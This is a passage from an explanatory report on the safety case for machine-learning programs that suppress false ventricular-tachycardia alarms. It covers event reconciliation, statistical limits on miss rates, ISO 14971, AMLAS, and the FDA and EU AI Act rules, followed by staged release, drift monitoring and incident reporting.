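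Each part of the system should account for every event it received from the previous part. The table shows an invented example of one day at a home-monitoring service.

| Hand-over | Events in | Events out | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors to server | 10,000 | 9,980 | 20 waiting for a connection | 0 |
| Server to technicians' queue | 9,980 | 9,080 | 400 duplicates | 500 |
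| Queue to technicians' decisions | 9,080 | 9,060 | 20 awaiting review | 0 |
| Urgent notices to doctors | 600 | 590 | 0 | 10 |

The 500 missing events suggest a fault like the one at Philips, and somebody should investigate them that day. The ten unconfirmed notices need attention sooner, because the technicians had already judged those events urgent. The service should match individual event numbers as well as totals, since ten lost events and ten duplicates would leave the total unchanged.

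It should count patients in the same way, comparing the number wearing a device with the number whose data technicians can see. This would reveal recordings held back because registration was incomplete and, on a hospital ward, monitors that had disconnected from the central station. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips Telemetry Monitor 5500 1.4 GHz* (2026) covers 909 telemetry monitors that may lose their settings and fail to reconnect. The entry reports no missed alarm or injury, but central staff would not receive alarms from a disconnected monitor.

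### What 300 events without a miss can show

Suppose a hospital collects 300 true events from a source other than its alarm log and finds that staff received an alarm for every one. By the same calculation as for suppressed alarms, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.99% at 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of finding no misses in 300 events is about 5% (0.9901³⁰⁰). When the review finds no misses, dividing three by the number of events approximates this limit. Any misses would raise it.

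| Misses among 300 events | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |

For a service that handles 10,000 true events a year, a 1% miss rate would mean 100 missed events. If a fault loses one event in 200, there is a 22% chance that a review of 300 events would include none of the lost ones. The reviewed events should also come from many different patients.

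The choice of events to review can matter more than their number. If Philips had reviewed events from the technicians' queue, it would have found none of the lost events, whether it reviewed 300 or 30,000, because the lost events never entered the queue. A reviewer checking for routing failures should therefore sample the events that arrived at the server, and one checking for detection failures should sample the stored waveforms.

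## Assembling the safety argument and monitoring it after release

A classifier score, an alarm rule and a policy on pausing alarms each cover only part of the process between the electrode and the nurse. A safety argument combines them into a structured claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For any way a patient could come to harm, whoever approves the system should be able to find what prevents it and the evidence that the prevention works.

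### From intended use to evidence

The safety argument starts with a statement of intended use. For example, a hypothetical program that reviews VT alarms is intended for one named model of bedside monitor and for adults in intensive care who have at least two readable ECG leads and a pulse waveform. It withholds the sound of an alarm that it classifies as false, unless the VT lasts long enough to trigger the 15-second rule described earlier. It does not affect alarms for asystole or ventricular fibrillation, and staff switch it off for patients with pacemakers.

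Each of those limits determines which evidence is relevant. Results from home recorders provide little evidence about this program, and if a hospital installs it on a telemetry ward, the safety argument no longer applies, even if the software runs well there.

The next step is to list the hazards. Most come from the alarm audit, the review of missed events and the override log. Walking through a shift with two or three nurses usually adds a few that engineers would not have thought of. Each hazard needs a control and evidence that the control works.

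| What could go wrong | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The program suppresses a true VT alarm | Several, worked through below | Silent trial, fault tests |
| A true alarm gets lost among needless ones | Suppression, and limits fitted to the patient | Alarm audit before and after |
| A nurse forgets that she paused an alarm | Two-minute, sound-only pause; alarms stay active at the central station | Timed washes, log of pauses |
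| An alarm never reaches the handset | Confirmed delivery, then escalation to a second nurse | Simulator test on a busy night |
| An update changes the meaning of a beat label | Mapping table that rejects unknown labels | Known example of every message, sent after each update |

A reviewer should also read the table from right to left. A test that supports no control adds nothing to the safety argument, even if it is good science. Controls can also create hazards. The short pause, for example, may tempt nurses to switch the alarm off, so it needs its own row.

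### One hazard worked through

In ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The analyst writes out the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Here, a patient goes into ventricular tachycardia while turning over in bed. The monitor detects it, but the program wrongly classifies it as electrode movement, and no alarm sounds. The nurse next door keeps working, and the patient loses his pulse.

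The severity is easy to determine, because the patient may die or suffer brain damage. The causes take more work to identify, and each needs a different control.

| Cause | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The patient still has a pulse during VT | Suppress only if pulses keep their normal size and spacing | Labelled recordings of VT with a pulse |
| The pulse signal is missing or noisy | Never suppress without a good pulse signal | Tests with signals removed or corrupted |
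| The patient's heartbeats are unlike those in the training data | Separate limits on misses for groups such as bundle branch block | Results by group, with numbers of patients |
| The program crashes or answers late | The alarm sounds unless the program answers within a second | Engineers stop the program during simulated VT |
| The program is simply wrong | The 15-second rule, and a log that an expert reads each day | Replay of sustained VT with suppression forced on |

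ISO 14971 ranks risk controls by preference, with safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. The order matters here because training can't help a nurse respond to an alarm she never hears.

Many such tables get the remaining risk wrong. Suppose a silent trial included 299 true VT alarms and the program would have suppressed none of them, which is enough to support a 1% limit on misses. The UCSF units had 12 alarms for VT lasting 30 seconds or more in their month, or about 144 a year. It would be a mistake to apply the 1% limit to these alarms and write "at most 1.4 a year" in the last column.

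That number is too low. Only about 7% of the true VT alarms at UCSF (excluding the one unusual patient) were for VT that lasted that long, so a trial with 299 true alarms would include about 21 of them. If none of those 21 were missed, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 13%, or 19 missed alarms a year. Most of those 19 would still sound, but 15 seconds late. If the 15-second rule failed in one case out of 20, about one patient a year could get no alarm at all.

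Even the one in 20 figure is an untested guess. The rule works only while the monitor keeps detecting VT, and the small or distorted complexes that cause the program's errors may also make the monitor stop detecting it. Short runs of VT end before the rule applies, so the daily reading of the log is the only protection for those.

The manufacturer and the hospital must then each accept the remaining risk. The manufacturer compares this risk with criteria it set before the analysis. If the risk is too high and no further control is practical, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to argue that the benefit outweighs it. That argument is currently weak for alarm suppression, because nobody has measured how many patients a quieter unit saves. The hospital accepts the risk for its own patients and staffing. A senior clinician with the authority to switch the program off should sign, and the entry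 should give a name, a date and the software version.

### What each standard contributes

ISO 14971 provides a process for identifying hazards, estimating and controlling risks, judging the remaining risk, and collecting information after release. It doesn't set an acceptable miss rate.

In 2026 ISO 14971 gained a companion for machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2. BSI's *Medical devices guidance on the application of ISO 14971* lists its subjects, including training data, bias, autonomy, model drift and continuous learning. The companion adds no requirements to ISO 14971, as Qualio's *ISO 14971 in the age of AI* explains. Qualio, which sells to device makers, somewhat overstates the companion's role in presenting it as filling a gap left by a standard for devices that never change after shipping. ISO 14971 already required manufacturers to monitor their products in use. A network with frozen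 weights doesn't change after shipping either, though everything around it does, including the patients and the electrodes.

The new document runs to roughly 40 pages. Enzyme, another vendor, quotes Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, who led the group that wrote it, warning that badly selected data can introduce bias. For the VT program, that means checking how many patients with bundle branch block were in the training set before looking at how well the network did on them.

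IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle. The manufacturer assigns the software to class A, B or C according to the harm a failure could cause. Class C, for possible death or serious injury, has the most demanding requirements, including a documented design, unit tests, version control and a procedure for resolving faults. The manufacturer also has to manage components it didn't write, such as the library that runs the neural network. Software can meet all these requirements and still classify VT badly, because the standard covers how manufacturers develop software and sets no accuracy requirement for classifiers.

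Under IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, the manufacturer identifies the tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone, improves the design through early trials, and finishes with a test in which representative users do those tasks. For the VT program, nurses might have to notice that suppression is on, find a suppressed alarm and switch the program off. Fifteen nurses is a common size for the final test. If none of them makes a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, so the test is a good way to find confusing screens but gives only weak evidence that errors are rare.

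### AMLAS and the argument for the classifier

These standards don't specify how to argue that a trained network is safe enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes the best-known published method. The method has six stages and combines a development process with "safety case patterns", which are argument templates with blanks for the particular system.

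| Stage | What the team does for the VT program |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Works out which part of the system's safety depends on the network |
| Safety requirements | Turns "don't hide true VT" into limits on misses, including with noise and missing signals |
| Data management | Shows that the recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keeps the verification data apart |
| Model learning | Records why it chose this network and how it tuned it |
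| Model verification | Tests the network on data that played no part in development |
| Deployment | Tests it inside the real monitor and plans how to catch wrong outputs and broken assumptions |

Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. If verification fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage and may find that the data never covered the patients named in the requirements.

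AMLAS covers only the machine-learned component. Its safety argument can be sound even if the alarm message goes to an empty office. York's group therefore published a second method, SACE, for the whole system in its surroundings. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE has eight stages and sits above AMLAS. A hospital that receives only an AMLAS argument should ask the supplier for the part that covers the monitor, the network and the staff.

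*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, promises assurance that a system "will perform safely and as expected", but no method can provide that by itself. AMLAS requires a team to write down its claims and reasons, which lets other people challenge them. However, a team with poor data can still complete every template.

### What a tidy argument can hide

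Critics of safety arguments worry most about confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that its product is safe will look for supporting evidence, and will tend to stop looking once it has some for each requirement. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod, which had flown for decades, was already safe.

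A monitoring supplier could easily make the same mistake with a classifier that has been on sale for years. A lack of complaints over that time is weak evidence of safety when the failure is an alarm that nobody hears.

A diagram of claims can also make unequal evidence look equal. A box labelled "miss rate below 1%" looks the same whether it rests on 299 alarms from 200 patients or 299 alarms from ten patients. A diagram doesn't expose wrong numbers either. Syed and Yasaei's earlier draft contained a "safety guarantee" that did not match the program's log, and it would have fitted into any template.

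The usual remedy is to pay someone to argue against the safety argument. That person asks how each claim could be false even if the evidence is true, then checks whether that has happened. For the VT program, the objections might include that annotators saw the network's answer, that some patients appear in both the training and test data, and that the monitor has been updated since the trial. The hospital should ask to see the objections and the replies, because if none are recorded, probably nobody has examined the argument closely.

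### The position in the United States

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 870.1025 Arrhythmia detector and alarm* (2011) defines an arrhythmia detector and alarm as a device that monitors an ECG and gives a visible or audible signal when an arrhythmia occurs. It places the device in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and makes it subject to "special controls", which are requirements specific to that type of device. Innolitics' more recent copy, *21 CFR 870.1025*, has the same definition and class.

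The special control is the FDA's guidance document *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm*. Most manufacturers reach the market by submitting a 510(k) notification showing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device.

Clearance therefore means that the FDA found the device as safe and effective as an earlier one when used as stated. It doesn't show that the device outperforms its competitors, reduces alarm fatigue or works on a particular hospital's patients. If the earlier device gave many false VT alarms, the new one may too. Under federal rules, any suggestion that clearance amounts to official approval is misleading. A buyer should also check that the cleared uses include live alarms, which DeepRhythmAI's do not.

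Retraining a network normally raises the question of whether a new FDA submission is needed. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the FDA has agreed to in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) describes the first final version of the FDA's guidance on these plans, from December 2024. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA final guidance PCCP streamlining FDA approval AI-enabled medical devices*.

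FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. For the VT program, the plan might allow retraining on recordings from a new brand of electrode. It would specify the test set, the number of new patients, the highest acceptable miss rate in each group, and what happens if a retrained version fails. Extending the program to children would be a new use and wouldn't belong in the plan.

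A hospital should find out whether a product has such a plan, because the software may then change without a new clearance. The contract can require the vendor to give notice of each change and provide the new test results. It can also let the hospital refuse an update until it has run the new version silently.

### The position in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software and equipment that monitor vital signs in class IIb, its second-highest class, if changes in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger. This includes heart-rhythm alarms. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess such a device before it is sold. Once it is on the market, the manufacturer must run a surveillance system and update its safety report at least once a year.

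The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency from its notion of a safety function, but its definition of a safety component also covers anything "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" health. A program for suppressing false alarms that can silence a VT alarm fits that description, even if its supplier calls it a convenience.

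The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates. These are the ones that matter for monitors:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on fitting the AI Act's duties into existing risk and quality systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance, with a voluntary template, on monitoring after release |
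| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

Human oversight is one of the duties that begin in 2028. Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A program that suppresses alarms invisibly would have trouble meeting these requirements. A visible mark for each suppressed alarm, a log and an off switch would be first steps toward compliance.

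Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system performs and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the Omnibus changes on the text of the Act, so it is easier to use than the amending regulation.

The Commission can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law gives equal or better protection. That range includes the manufacturer's duties in Article 14 but not the hospital's in Article 26. The manufacturer's oversight duties could therefore shrink by August 2027, while the hospital's stay as they are.

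A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a product model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A manufacturer that plans to retrain its network after that date should ask early whether retraining counts as a significant change.

In *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, expects one combined assessment under both laws but warns that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act. The Omnibus lets existing notified bodies assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, leaving a gap of about six months before the duties begin.

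Some of these rules may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposed revising the device rules and changing how the AI Act lists them. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains that the listing change would have taken medical devices out of most of the AI Act, and that the Council and Parliament rejected it in their agreement of 7 May 2026. In *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the overlap between the device rules and the AI Act to come up again during the revision.

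According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the Parliament's public health committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws and ensure that health institutions have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The committee's position isn't law, so manufacturers should plan for August 2028.

### Releasing the program in stages

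The first stage is the silent trial described earlier. The hospital should record the program's decisions, the experts' labels, how long the program took to process each VT alarm, and whether the 15-second rule would have applied. It should write down the result it needs before looking at any data.

The silent stage should cover more units than the first live stage. Dividing the UCSF figures equally among the five units, with the unusual patient left out, gives each unit about 34 true and 670 false VT alarms a month. At that rate, one unit would need almost nine months to collect 299 true alarms, while all five together would need two months.

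If the results are good enough, the hospital switches the program on in a single unit. This stage shows how staff behave when the monitor is quieter, which silent running can't show. They may respond faster to the remaining alarms, but they may also look at the patient less often because they trust the silence. Observing staff for a few hours before and after the switch would help to show which of these happens.

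The stopping rules have to exist before the first live day, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the program. One possible set is:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A patient in sustained VT gets no alarm, or gets it more than 20 seconds after the monitor detects VT | Switch off everywhere and investigate |
| The program suppresses two true VT alarms on one unit in a month | Switch off on that unit and review both |
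| Experts fall more than three days behind in labelling suppressed alarms | Switch off until they catch up |

The second rule's threshold of two wrong suppressions a month is based on how many the unit would expect by chance. With 34 true alarms a month and a miss rate of 1%, the unit would expect 0.34 wrong suppressions, and two or more would occur in about 5% of months. If the miss rate were really 5%, two or more would occur in about half of all months, so the rule would probably stop the program within a month or two. At a 1% miss rate, there is a 43% chance of at least one false stop in a year. That seems acceptable, because a false stop only brings back the old alarms for a few days.

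The rule works only if experts label every suppressed alarm. If the program suppresses 80% of the false alarms, they would have about 18 to label each day, which would take perhaps 20 minutes. Labelling a random sample would take less time but be far less useful. At a 5% miss rate, a monthly sample of 100 suppressed alarms would have only about a one in four chance of including a true alarm.

Any charge nurse should be able to switch the program off without calling the supplier, but switching it back on should require the agreement of the people who approved it. When the hospital extends the program to another unit, it should start with a short silent run there, particularly if the patients differ. A cardiac surgery unit has many more patients with pacing wires than a general unit, so a good month in the general unit is weak evidence that the program will work well in cardiac surgery.

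### Watching for drift

Performance can fall after release even if nobody changes the network. The hospital may admit different patients, buy cheaper electrodes or install monitor firmware with a new filter, and each of these changes shows up differently in the data.

| Change | Likely first sign | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| More patients with bundle branch block | A few beds with many VT alarms | Results for that group |
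| New electrodes | More unreadable leads | Old and new electrodes compared in the same weeks |
| New monitor firmware | A jump in alarm counts on one date | The same stored recordings replayed through both versions |
| A changed VT limit | More or fewer alarms, with a different share true | A new estimate of both rates |

Replaying stored recordings is cheap and should follow every update. It can't detect a change in patients, because the recordings stay the same.

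The size of the effect is hard to predict. The rules that won the 2015 competition silenced true alarms more than twice as often in one collection as in another. A hospital that replaces its monitors or takes over another hospital's patients could face a similar change.

Alarm rate and PPV are the easiest figures to follow, and they can mislead badly. Suppose new electrodes make the program readier to suppress.

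| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True VT alarms | 100 | 100 |
| False VT alarms | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms suppressed | 720 | 810 |
| True alarms suppressed | 1 | 10 |
| PPV of the alarms that sound | 35% | 50% |

Ten times as many true alarms have been suppressed, yet a monthly chart would show an improvement because the unit is quieter and the PPV has risen. Detecting this loss requires labels for the suppressed alarms, so the labelling has to continue for as long as the program runs.

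The hospital should break down both rates by groups chosen in advance, such as bundle branch block, age, unit and electrode type. One unit may have only four or five true alarms a month in a group, too few for a reliable monthly rate. The manufacturer can combine results from many hospitals, and the contract should require it to share them. Annotators can also become stricter or more lenient over time, which the hospital can detect by mixing 20 old alarms with settled labels into each month's batch.

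### Reporting incidents and going back

The hospital will learn of some failures from a complaint or an emergency before they appear in any chart. In the United States, a hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days about a death that a device may have caused, and must tell the manufacturer about a serious injury. It has no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so a suppressed VT alarm that a passing nurse noticed could go unreported outside the hospital. Staff should report it anyway, because the manufacturer may have to tell the FDA about a malfunction that could kill if it happened again.

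In the EU, the manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died. A useful report includes the stored waveforms, the software versions, the settings and the override log.

The report should also prompt a review of the hazard table. If a true alarm disappeared because a technician had loosened the pulse-quality check, the table needs a new cause, a new control and new evidence. The remaining risk must also be signed off again, because the earlier approval covered a smaller risk.

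Going back to an earlier version is the quickest way to control a problem after an update, provided the hospital has kept that version and practised restoring it. The hospital should check that the old software still works with the current monitor firmware, because evidence from last year's combination may not apply. If there is any doubt, the safest choice is to turn suppression off completely. Staff need warning first, because false VT alarms on the unit in the example would rise from four or five a day to about 22, and the nurses there would be used to believing them.
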